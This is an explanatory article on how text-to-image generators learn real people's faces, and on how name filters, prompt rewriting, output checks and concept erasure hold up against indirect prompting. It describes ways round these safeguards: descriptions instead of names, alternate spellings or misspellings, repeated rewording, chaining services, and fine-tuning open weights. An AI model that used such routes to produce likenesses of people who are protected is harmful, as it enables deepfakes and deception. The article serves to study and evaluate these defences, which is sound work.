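# How well identity restrictions in image generators hold up against indirect prompting

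## What does an image generator know about a real person?

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include OpenAI's DALL-E, Google's Imagen and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. Developers train these programs on millions or billions of captioned pictures, mostly from the web, many of which show real people. As a result, a generator can often use just a film star's name to produce a photorealistic image of the star in a place they have never visited.

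An identity restriction is any measure meant to stop an image generator from depicting a particular real person. A service may refuse the name, filter prompts or check the finished picture, and a developer may edit the model itself so that the name no longer produces the person's face. Indirect prompting tries to get around these measures by asking for the person without using the name, through a description, an allusion, an optimised input or a reference image. How well a restriction works against indirect prompting depends on what the generator learned about the person and which part of that learning the restriction affects.

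Saying that a generator "knows" someone is shorthand for saying that some input makes it produce a face people recognise as that person's. Recognition is a matter of judgement, even in law. In *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) traced the law of likeness from a French ruling of 1858 to recent American celebrity lawsuits. They found no objective criterion, only the question of whether viewers could take the picture to be of that person.

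### From prompt to picture

Most research on identity restrictions uses diffusion models, particularly Stable Diffusion, because anyone can download its weights (the numbers a network learns in training). The harmless prompt "Albert Einstein walking in the street", from *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) by Zarei, Basu and colleagues, can illustrate how it works.

Training comes first. An encoder compresses each training picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent. The training program adds random noise to the latent, and a neural network, the denoiser, learns to predict that noise with the help of the picture's caption. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, give the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

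$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ the encoded caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction. The formula is the average squared error and has no term specific to people or names. But a network trained on many noisy photographs of Einstein captioned with his name makes smaller errors if the name shifts its predictions towards white hair and a moustache. Training therefore produces that shift, whether or not developers wanted it.

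Generation runs the process backwards, starting from the text. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that guides the image. Stable Diffusion typically uses the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Inside the encoder the tokens influence one another, so the numbers for "Einstein" also reflect "Albert". *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) found that, for attributes such as objects and styles, restoring a single layer of the encoder at the subject's last token was enough to bring back a corrupted image. In the denoiser, the same knowledge was spread over many layers. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) found no such bottleneck in the text encoders of SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion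 model, or DeepFloyd, another image generator, and concluded that it arises only where CLIP is the sole text encoder.

Next the program generates the latent seed, an array of random numbers. The denoiser predicts which part of the array is noise, the program removes some of it, and the cycle repeats until a clean latent remains. A decoder then expands this latent into the finished picture. Changing the seed changes the street, pose and coat, but the man still looks like Einstein if the network has learned the name well.

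The prompt enters at every cycle, through a mechanism known as cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, introduced into this kind of model. Each position $i$ in the developing image has a query vector $q_i$. Each text token $j$ has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$, both computed from its embedding. The layer works out how strongly each position draws on each token,

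$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\langle q_i, k_j\rangle/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_r \exp(\langle q_i, k_r\rangle/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors, and passes on the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. Positions where a head is forming can take most of their text information from "Einstein", and positions around it from "street". The denoiser never receives the name as a word. It receives vectors, and any other input that produced similar vectors would have a similar effect. Much of the trouble with identity restrictions starts from that fact.

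Zarei and colleagues measured how much the tokens for a target, such as a celebrity or an animal, contributed at each block of the network. They then fed the blocks with the largest contributions a neutral prompt in which a generic placeholder replaced the target. The target tended to disappear from the picture. In FLUX, a newer generator, this intervention suppressed celebrities much more than animals, which suggests that knowledge of celebrities occupies fewer blocks. The intervention changed no weights, so a face can disappear from the output even though the network retains everything it learned about it.

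One more ingredient makes the prompt bite. *Classifier-free guidance*, from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), uses a single network that has learned to predict noise both with a prompt and with an empty one. At each step the program runs both predictions and combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

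The bracket holds the difference that the prompt makes. With $\alpha = 0$ the prompt has no effect, with $\alpha = 1$ the result is the ordinary prompted prediction, and with anything larger the program exaggerates the difference. If the unprompted prediction for one number in the latent is 0.2 and the prompted one is 0.3, the combined value at $\alpha = 7.5$ is 0.95. A modest tendency towards Einstein's features can therefore become an unmistakable Einstein. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the technique. A developer can also reverse the arithmetic to push the image away from a person.

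Not every current service works exactly this way. Many newer diffusion models replace the older denoiser design with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. FLUX keeps a separate branch for the prompt and merges it with the image in shared attention layers, while SANA, another recent model, encodes the prompt with a small language model instead of CLIP. Some services generate images autoregressively, piece by piece, much as a chat model generates words. The details of latent seeds and cross-attention edits may not transfer to these systems. But they still learn from captioned pictures to connect text with appearance, and the prompt still shapes the image through numbers that more than one wording can approximate.

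### How a name gets a face

An image generator can link a name to a face in two places, the text encoder and the denoiser, which seem to need very different amounts of data to do it.

CLIP learns from pairs of pictures and captions. Training moves the embedding of each picture towards that of its caption. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) measured how few training pictures of a person CLIP needs to link their face to their name. The researchers gave CLIP models up to 30 photographs of each person and 1,000 candidate names, each in 21 phrasings. They counted a person as recognised if the model matched most of the photographs to the right name in at least one phrasing. The largest model recognised three in five of the people who appeared only 25 to 50 times in a training set of 400 million pairs.

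They also ran a more controlled version, adding chosen people to a set of 2.8 million pairs. Ten pictures were enough for about two people in three, and one picture was enough for about one in four. False alarms were rare. The large-scale experiment had only eight people who were absent from the data, which is a small sample, but the controlled one had a hundred, and its false-positive rate stayed below 1.8%.

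A model that can recognise a face cannot necessarily draw it. A generator that uses CLIP to read prompts takes only CLIP's text encoder, which can give a name a distinctive embedding but contains no picture of the person. The denoiser still has to learn which face belongs with that embedding. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many training pictures this requires, a number it calls the imitation threshold.

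The direct way to find out how many pictures of a person a model needs before it can imitate them would be to train a series of models on increasing numbers of pictures of the same person. The researchers estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single concept with up to 100,000 pictures, so they instead compared how well existing models imitated different people. They took 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, found every caption that mentioned each name in LAION (a family of public datasets of web pictures and captions), and used face recognition to discard pictures in which the person did not appear. On average, only about 60% of the pictures whose captions mentioned a person or an artist's style actually showed that person or style. They then generated 1,000 images per person and scored how closely the faces resembled the training photographs. Finally, they ordered the people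 by number of pictures and used a statistical procedure to find the point where the scores jump.

| Model | Training data | Threshold, celebrities | Threshold, politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | 626 | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION-2B, English | 399 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-2B, English | 371 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 617 | 385 |

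An image generator needs a few hundred pictures of a person to draw them recognizably, whereas CLIP needs a few dozen or fewer to recognize them. These thresholds are approximate. The figure of 399 has a spread of about 85 either way, and each threshold describes a group rather than any individual in it. The method also treats every photograph as equally useful, which is clearly not quite right. Among people with under 1,000 images, politicians have about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, and Verma and colleagues suspect that this explains the politicians' lower threshold. The celebrity Cacee Cobb had 706 pictures but was alone in only six of them, and the model drew her poorly.

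Still, two checks support the general size of the estimate. Fifteen people rated generated images of 40 celebrities, and their judgments of who was recognisable agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time. When the researchers further trained a pretrained model on people and styles absent from its original training data, imitation began at about 250 pictures.

The actor Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception to the threshold. The English LAION set had only 172 pictures under that name, well below the threshold, yet the model drew her far better than it drew people with similar counts. The set also had 12,177 pictures under the spelling "Thandie Newton". The text encoder gives the two spellings nearly the same embedding (a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction), so the model drew the face it had learned under one spelling when prompted with the other. This happened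 without any deliberate attack, and a list of blocked names that contained only one of the spellings would have missed it.

### Why most names mean nothing to the model

Few private individuals have hundreds of clear, captioned photographs on the public web. Even the celebrity list, which deliberately covered a wide range of fame, included more than two dozen people with no pictures in the English LAION set. Bariach and colleagues write that models trained on many different people tend to blend their features into average faces, and that public figures are easier to generate because public datasets contain labelled pictures of them.

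Private people's faces are probably in the data too. For *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, an earlier version of the threshold study, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) downloaded 100,000 random pictures from the English LAION set and found faces in about 57,000. At that rate, the full set of 2.3 billion contains more than a billion pictures with faces. A stranger's holiday snapshot may well be among them. Without a name in the caption, though, the network learns something about faces in general from the snapshot, but users have no word to call up that particular face.

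An image generator produces a face even when the prompt contains a name it doesn't know. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four generators, using the names of 1,269 public figures from Wikipedia who ranged from very famous to obscure. Each real name was paired with a similar invented one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for "Jodie Foster". A famous person's real name tends to produce the same face each time, while the invented name produces plausible strangers who vary from one image to the next and whose looks follow whatever the name suggests about sex or ethnic background.

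That consistency can be used to test whether a name is real, without a photograph of the person or access to the model's internals. Alper and colleagues combined it with a measure of how much a name's faces resemble those of other names. In SDXL, they could tell real names from invented ones 79% of the time, and about 90% of the time among the more famous half. For the least famous tenth, the test could not tell real names from invented ones better than chance in any of the four models.

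Fame only roughly predicts how well a model can draw a person's likeness. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 depending on the model, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Models can also differ on the same person. The SDXL models drew a fairly faithful face for the actor Casey Wilson, while the FLUX models drew a generic one. Users have speculated that FLUX's developer rewrote the captions or removed personal names before training.

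### What a restriction might take away

A restriction can aim at three different things, and it is easy to take success at one for success at another.

The narrowest aim of an identity restriction is to stop the generator from linking a person's name to their face. If this works, the prompt "Albert Einstein walking in the street" produces an image of some other man, just as an unknown name would. This may be enough for a developer if users only type names.

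A broader aim is to close the other routes to the same face. There may be many, including a second spelling, a nickname, a famous role, a description of a well-known photograph, or an embedding that matches no word but still leads the denoiser to produce the face. Concept erasure means changing a trained model, usually its weights, so that it stops producing a chosen concept. Pham and colleagues suspected that early erasure methods mostly left these other routes open. They hypothesized that the methods act as a kind of input filter, disabling only the usual words for a concept while the concept itself remains in the model.

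The most ambitious aim is to remove the ability to draw that face, whatever the input. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes avoidance, which guides generation away from a concept, from erasure that destroys the model's capacity to produce it. Complete destruction may be unrealistic for faces. A generator that can draw a wide range of plausible strangers can probably come close to almost any face given the right input, including faces that were not in its training data. Removing that ability entirely would leave it useless for portraits. A more reasonable goal is to make the person's face no easier to generate than a stranger's.

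### Where a restriction can sit

| Place | What the developer does | What the model still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes the person's pictures, or the names in their captions, before training | Little, if the filter misses little |
| Weights | Edits the trained network | Depends on the method |
| Steering | Pushes each denoising step away from the person | Everything |
| Prompt check | Blocks listed names or suspicious requests | Everything |
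| Chat-model refusal | Has a chat model decline requests before they reach the generator | Everything |
| Output check | Runs a classifier on the finished picture and withholds matches | Everything |

Filtering the training data seems to be the cleanest solution, and the imitation threshold gives developers a target, since a model probably couldn't imitate a person by name if only a few dozen pictures of them remained. But filters miss some pictures, as the Newton case suggests they would, and removing someone after training means retraining the model from the start, so developers turned to repairs that don't require full retraining.

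Steering during generation reuses the arithmetic of classifier-free guidance. In safe latent diffusion, the program computes an extra prediction for the unwanted concept and subtracts a correction only where generation is heading towards that concept. The strength of the correction is hard to set. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, for broad categories of unsafe content, weak steering leaves the concept in the picture, while strong steering spoils harmless parts of it.

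Unlike the safeguards earlier in the chain, an output check examines the face itself, so it works the same way however the user phrased the request. But it needs the right faces on file and a threshold for how close a resemblance is too close, a question the courts have left to viewers.

### Who might try to get round it

The same restriction can stop one user and fail against another, depending on their access to the model. Someone who can only type prompts into a public service has black-box access, which means they submit text and receive either a picture or a refusal. They can rephrase, describe and allude, but they cannot see the embeddings or switch off a check. With this access, indirect prompting can produce likenesses only of people the model has already learned to depict.

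Where a service accepts reference images, a user can also upload a photograph to supply the face that the prompt leaves out. It then matters little whether the model ever learned the person's name.

Someone who runs the generator on their own computer has white-box access to its weights, and most of the table above no longer applies. They can delete the prompt check, the output check and the steering, leaving only what developers did to the data and the weights. Pham and colleagues assumed an attacker of this sort, who has the edited model, knowledge of the erasure method, some example pictures from a search engine and a fair amount of computing power. They did not allow the attacker to change the weights, because enough further training on photographs can restore an erased person, which would make the attack trivial. Attackers outside the laboratory have no such restriction. Bariach and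 colleagues describe online communities that train open models on chosen people and share the results, with "Celebrity" as one of the tags.

Blocking a private individual's name does little to protect them, because the model never learned to link that name to their appearance. The greater risk is that anyone with an open-weights model and a modest set of the person's photographs can train it to make that link.

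## Do image services stop users who describe instead of name?

A public image service can leave what its model learned about famous faces intact and rely on checks of the prompt and the picture. Some companies also let people ask not to appear. Whether a check stops a user who describes someone without naming them depends mostly on whether it is applied to the prompt or to the face in the picture.

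### What a list of names can catch

A name filter compares the words of a prompt with a list. A filter meant to prevent pictures of Albert Einstein blocks any prompt containing "Einstein" but accepts a request for the physicist who developed the theory of relativity, since none of those words is on the list. The generator may still draw him, because the captions it was trained on often mention physics and relativity alongside his name.

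The company could add descriptions to the list, but a famous person can be described in countless ways, mostly with ordinary words like "physicist" that a service can't ban. Even names have variants, as with the two spellings of Thandiwe Newton's first name.

The same filter also refuses prompts from people who don't want a picture of Einstein. They might want an Einstein ring, a circle of light that can form when one galaxy lies behind another, or a scene from the opera *Einstein on the Beach*. Names that are also ordinary words cause more trouble. A filter that blocks the surnames of American presidents would refuse a prompt about a rose bush or an old Ford, and one that blocks the surname of the former British prime minister Theresa May would refuse a prompt that mentions the month. If the filter also looks for names inside longer words, it would block "Oxford" because it contains "Ford".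 Engineers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name early obscenity filters rejected.

Requiring the first name and surname together removes most of these false alarms, but it lets through prompts that use only the surname or a nickname. It also still blocks prompts about the many people who share a full name with someone famous. A developer can trade misses for false alarms by changing the list, but no list removes both, because the filter matches text without identifying the person it refers to.

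### What a language model adds

A language model can respond to the meaning of a request by refusing it or by rewriting the prompt so that the generator never receives the name. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) recorded both practices over several months.

The researchers collected news headlines about eight American politicians, including both presidential candidates, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn each headline into a request for a photograph. They also had it reword each request once, which gave 400 prompts in total, each naming a politician. They sent all of them weekly for 18 weeks, from August to the end of November 2024, to OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core and StarryAI, a less-studied service running a version of Stable Diffusion XL.

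OpenAI refused about 17% of the 7,200 requests. It rewrote the others before they reached the generator, and users could not turn the rewriting off. Tim Walz became "a Caucasian male politician" and Josh Shapiro "a male public figure". Only 1% of the rewritten prompts still named a politician, and in most of those the rewriting had treated Vance as a first name, as in "a man named Vance". Otherwise the prompts changed little. The weekly average similarity in meaning between the original and rewritten prompts never fell below 0.92, where 1 means identical.

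A false alarm does less harm when the service rewrites the prompt than when it refuses, because the user still gets a picture. Rewriting probably works because the replacements are so vague. Thousands of men fit "a male public figure", so nothing in that phrase points the generator to Shapiro in particular. A prompt with enough detail about his office, age and looks might still produce his likeness without naming him. Greene and colleagues counted refusals and rewrites but did not measure resemblance, so their 1% is the rate at which names got through, and the rate for faces could be higher or lower.

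If a user describes the person from the start, the rewriter has no name to delete. The request gets through unless the language model works out who the user means and also decides that the rules cover it. Language models can often do the first for famous people, but the audit gives reason to doubt the second, because small changes in wording altered the decision even when the prompt included the name. When OpenAI blocked one version of a request, it blocked the reworded version only 25% of the time. Stability AI made the same decision on both versions in 96% of cases, but most of those must be pairs that it let through, because it blocked almost nothing for most of the period. Across the three services, only three prompts were refused in every week of the study.

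This inconsistency helps users who try again. Suppose a check stops a forbidden request nine times in ten, and each rewording gets an independent decision. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. This is only a rough illustration, because real decisions are not fully independent and a company can suspend users who keep trying. Still, the refusal rate per request can overstate how well a restriction stops a persistent user.

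Newer systems can also use more knowledge to interpret a request. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator built into the chat model that can use everything the model has learned. ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, added a "thinking mode" that can search the web before drawing. A language model that can identify who held an office in a given year is presumably better at spotting a disguised request for that person, but also better at working out whom to draw. An older generator could do the latter only if it had learned the link between the description and the face from its training captions.

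### What checking the picture adds

An output check examines the generated face rather than the prompt, so it can catch a likeness that nobody asked for. For example, a generator may draw a well-known singer when given a vague request for a singer, which no check of the prompt would reveal.

OpenAI's recent products combine both kinds of check. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), classifiers first examine the request and can refuse it. A "safety reasoning model" that handles both text and images then checks all of the generator's inputs and the resulting image.

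OpenAI tested the two layers with prompts designed to produce images that break its rules, such as those on violence and sexual content. An automated grader assessed each image ten times, and the consensus determined whether the image broke the rules. OpenAI then counted how many of the rule-breaking images each layer would have caught.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
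| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| At least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The image check caught most of the rule-breaking images that the prompt check would have let through, 129 of 156 in instant mode and 184 of 242 in thinking mode. The prompt check also caught 60 of the 87 images that the image check missed in instant mode. Some violations are probably easier to see in the request, where the user has stated what the picture is supposed to show.

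The prompt check's catch rate fell from 77% to 48%. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn forbidden requests into harmless pictures, and only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22% in instant mode. The forbidden images that remained may have come mostly from requests whose text looked innocent. If so, a text check does worst on the requests most like a description that avoids a name.

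OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives a simpler leakage rate for the next generation, two models called Sunburst and Flare. The safeguards failed to stop a forbidden image on 1.09% of adversarial prompts for Sunburst and 1.41% for Flare. The rate for Images 2.0 on the same test was 1.64%, and none of the differences in this rate was statistically significant. The earlier card reported 0.9% for Images 2.0 in instant mode, so the result depends a good deal on the test.

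None of these figures is a leakage rate for real people. The Images 2.5 card has a political category, with rates of 0.35% and 0.71%. It puts "fabricated or compromising" pictures of real people in a mixed category, with rates of 1.64% and 1.53%, that also includes religious figures, attempts to defeat the safeguards and requests based on images. An ordinary picture of a senator at a rally might break no rule, in which case it would not count as a leak however the user had asked for it. To measure how well a service resists descriptions, a tester would have to request the same people by name and by description, on the same service in the same week, and ask judges who had not seen the prompts to identify the faces.

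Even a very low rate would matter at the current scale. In OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which announced its newest image model on November 4, the company put its output at 4 billion images a week. If one in a million showed someone the rules protect, that would be 4,000 pictures a week. (The percentages in the system cards don't apply to this total, because most users aren't trying to break the rules.)

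Outside research also suggests that it is worth checking both the prompt and the picture. *$PC^2$* (2026) studied requests for political images of specific public figures. The generators blocked every plain request but let through up to 86% of indirect ones. Adding a check on the prompt and another on the picture cut that figure to 11%.

An output check still has to recognise the person, which it doesn't need to do to detect gore or nudity. A multimodal model can probably recognise a president unaided. For a local councillor it would need reference photographs, and collecting these for every such figure would raise privacy problems. OpenAI describes its monitor as a model that reasons about the user's intent and the content rules, and doesn't mention a database of faces.

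### Which people the services protect

None of these checks matters if the company allows the picture, and the companies have changed their minds about that several times.

OpenAI promised in January 2024 that DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates, according to Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch. That August, Michigan Public (2024) reported that ChatGPT still prohibited images of political figures. Greene and colleagues cite OpenAI's count of more than 250,000 rejected requests for images of members of the two main presidential tickets in the month before the election.

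OpenAI loosened its rules when it launched GPT-4o image generation in March 2025. According to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), public figures who did not want to appear now had to fill out a form. Joanne Jang, who had led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, argued that employees of AI labs should not decide what people may create.

An opt-out moves the burden from the company to the person, who has to know that the form exists. The company must still connect the name on the form to a request or a picture. If it does this by checking prompts for the name, a description may get past the check, just as it would with a list the company had written itself. Comparing faces would hold up better.

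In the autumn of 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how much the services' rules differed by asking six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, allowed all fifteen. Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. Google's Gemini was among the strictest until a new release that October, after which it made realistic images of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo.

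Sora, OpenAI's video app, was the strictest. People could opt in by creating a "cameo" of themselves for others to use, and in the Tow Center's test the app showed a person only if the user had tagged that person's cameo. OpenAI said Sora was stricter than ChatGPT because realistic video and sound carry a greater risk of deception. But the detection company Reality Defender produced deepfakes on Sora within a day of its release, using more sophisticated methods than the Tow Center's.

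The test used one kind of scene and asked for people directly, so it shows what the services would draw in October 2025 but gives little evidence of whether they would stop users who describe a person instead. Grok and Meta AI both produced images when asked for Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, but neither got his face right. He had been nationally known for only months, so the models' training data probably included few captioned pictures of him. A tester who looked only at the faces might have wrongly concluded that the services restricted images of him.

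### Evaded, unenforced or never forbidden

When a service produces a misleading picture of a politician, the user may have got around a restriction that normally works, the company may have a rule it does not enforce, or its policy may allow the picture. Many published tests combine all three cases into one failure rate.

*Fake Image Factories*, a March 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested ChatGPT Plus, Midjourney, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. The center, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, wrote 40 prompts about the American election and ran each on all four services. The services produced election disinformation in 41% of the 160 runs, and Midjourney produced it in 65% of its 40 runs. The successful prompts included plain requests, by name, for Biden in a hospital bed and Trump in a cell. ChatGPT Plus,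 Midjourney and Image Creator all had policies against election disinformation at the time, so at least part of the 41% reflects rules that the companies did not enforce. Another part doesn't involve anyone's likeness, because the prompts also included scenes such as ballots in a dumpster.

Midjourney then pledged to block images of Biden and Trump in the run-up to the election. In June, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories II* (2024) found that it still made misleading images of the two men in 50% of tests. Getting round the block took very little effort, sometimes only a trivial change in how the tester typed the prompt. That would be consistent with a filter that compares strings of letters.

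Enforcement can also change without any announcement. In the audit by Greene and colleagues, Stability AI refused almost no prompts until late October 2024, two weeks before the US election, when its refusal rate jumped to about 64%, some 85 times the previous week's. The researchers saw no clear change in its policy. The service mainly refused prompts about the candidates for president and vice president, at a rate of 96%, compared with 31.5% for other politicians. The increase ended two weeks after the election. A test in September would have suggested that the service had no identity restriction, though by the eve of the vote it was among the strictest available. StarryAI refused no prompts in any week. Kayser-Bril, who tested popular systems before that year's European elections, found that two of the largest providers were not following safeguards they had recently announced.

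Grok's results mostly reflect a permissive policy. It drew everyone the Tow Center asked for, and testers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, got a reply from Grok that its rules did not list election disinformation among disallowed activities. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, ran 20 prompts based on false news stories through three generators. It counted usable images for 16 of the prompts from Grok, 9 from Midjourney and 2 from DALL·E. The gap between Grok and DALL·E at least partly reflects what the companies wanted to prevent, not just how well their safeguards work.

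OpenAI has since loosened its rules. In October 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* reported that the company's new generator made images supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The prompts differed from those in the earlier test, so the two results don't establish a trend, though looser rules would tend to allow more such images.

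This 80% and the rate of under 1% that OpenAI reports for political content could both be right, because they measure different things. OpenAI uses its own prompts and grader to count images that break its own policy, while NewsGuard counts images that would help spread a false claim. An unflattering picture of a candidate could comply with OpenAI's policy and still count as a failure in NewsGuard's test. NewsGuard's figure is probably more informative for someone who wants to know whether a service will depict a particular candidate, since it at least concerns real, named people.

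The Brennan Center's tests are the most recent to cover several services, although they concern election scenes and documents and do not measure whether the services drew recognisable people. In the spring of 2026, all six generators tested produced convincing fakes, such as a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box or a government memo about ineligible voters. When Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated the tests in October for *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, only OpenAI had made real improvements, with ChatGPT now answering the election fraud prompts with cartoons. A cartoon is less likely to deceive anyone, but it can still be a recognisable likeness, so this fix would do little for a person who does not want to appear at all.

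Two services had become easier to misuse. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused in April. Gemini made more realistic images than before and no longer put a visible watermark on them, though an invisible one remained, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The other services had changed little.

Safeguards also varied within a single product. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an early test in which ChatGPT's slower version would produce a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and refused to remove the label. The faster version removed it on request. OpenAI had fixed this by October.

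Ahmed also found that generators often drew most of the scene but left out the incriminating detail instead of openly refusing. Runway, a video and image service, replaced the ballots in one picture with ordinary mail. The testers then gave that picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back when asked. OpenAI's old practice of replacing a politician with an anonymous man similarly left the user with a finished scene that lacked only the politician's face. How much protection such substitutions give depends partly on what the most permissive service available to the user will add.

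## How is a person erased from a model's weights?

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can switch off its checks, and retraining the model on cleaner data takes a lot of computing time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours. That model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on a test where version 1.4 produced 796.

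Concept erasure changes the trained model instead, often in minutes. Researchers published the first generation of methods in 2023, mostly for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and later work still relies on them. For example, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses three as baselines.

### Reversing the effect of the name

Gandikota and colleagues proposed Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which trains a model to move away from a person's face whenever the prompt contains their name. The developer needs no photographs, only the name, such as "Albert Einstein", and a frozen copy of the original model for reference.

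At each training step, the model being edited turns noise partway into a picture, with the name as its prompt. The frozen copy then makes two noise predictions for the half-finished picture, one with the name and one with an empty prompt. The training program combines them into a target and adjusts the edited model so that its own prediction for the name moves closer to that target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

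Here $\theta^*$ stands for the frozen weights, $c$ for the encoded name and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. The term in brackets is the difference that classifier-free guidance adds, but here it is subtracted.

Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the frozen model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.8 with the name. With $\eta = 1$, the target is $0.2 - (0.8 - 0.2) = -0.4$, so the edited model learns to lower the prediction by 0.6 when given the name instead of raising it by 0.6. Guidance magnifies this reversal during generation. At a guidance strength of 7.5, the frozen model would use $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.6 = 4.7$, while the edited one would use $0.2 - 7.5 \times 0.6 = -4.3$, assuming its unprompted prediction is still 0.2.

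Across the whole latent, this steers each step away from what the name used to contribute. If "Einstein" used to add white hair and a moustache, the edited model tends to draw someone without them. A target of 0.2 would have been enough to make the model ignore the name. The target of $-0.4$ goes further, but it doesn't determine who or what appears in Einstein's place.

The formula comes from a goal about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues wanted the edited model to produce each picture $x$ with probability

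$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}},$$

which divides the picture's original probability by the probability that it shows Einstein. Pictures that clearly show him become rarer. Bayes' rule expresses the denominator through the model's prompted and unprompted distributions, and a standard result turns each of those into a noise prediction, which gives the target above.

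A model that fully met this goal would rarely draw Einstein, however the user asked for him. But the training enforces the goal only when the prompt is his name, so the model may fall well short of it for other prompts.

Developers also choose which weights to train. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the denoiser, while ESD-u changes the others. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed traces of it from pictures in other artists' styles. ESD-x mostly took effect when the prompt named Van Gogh, so they recommended it for erasing artists' styles. Researchers who later tested ESD on celebrities also used ESD-x. It leaves other people's likenesses intact, but the erasure largely depends on the prompt containing the person's name.

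### Giving the name to a stranger

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) overwrite the target concept with an "anchor", a broader or similar concept, to control what the model generates instead. They tested the method on characters, painting styles and memorised pictures. The closest case to a person was probably Grumpy Cat, whose name they trained the model to treat as "cat".

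For Einstein the anchor could be "man". ChatGPT would write 200 prompts about a man, the original model would generate 1,000 pictures from them, and the program would make a second copy of each prompt with "Albert Einstein" in place of "man". Training then reduces the difference between the model's predictions for the two prompts:

$$\left\lVert \text{sg}\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{man}}, t)\right] - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{Einstein}}, t) \right\rVert$$

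The "sg", for stop-gradient, means the program treats the prediction for "man" as fixed. Without it, training could also close the gap by making ordinary men look like Einstein. If the prediction for "man" is 0.3, the target for the name is 0.3, whatever the model previously predicted for the name.

A variant pairs the pictures of ordinary men with captions that name Einstein and trains the model on them as usual. This took longer to work and harmed related concepts more. Kumari and colleagues also tried increasing the model's error on the target, which damaged related concepts too.

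Their method takes about five minutes per concept and can change the cross-attention weights, the text embedding or the whole denoiser. A slight misspelling of the name could get around the erasure when only the embedding was edited, but not when the cross-attention weights were.

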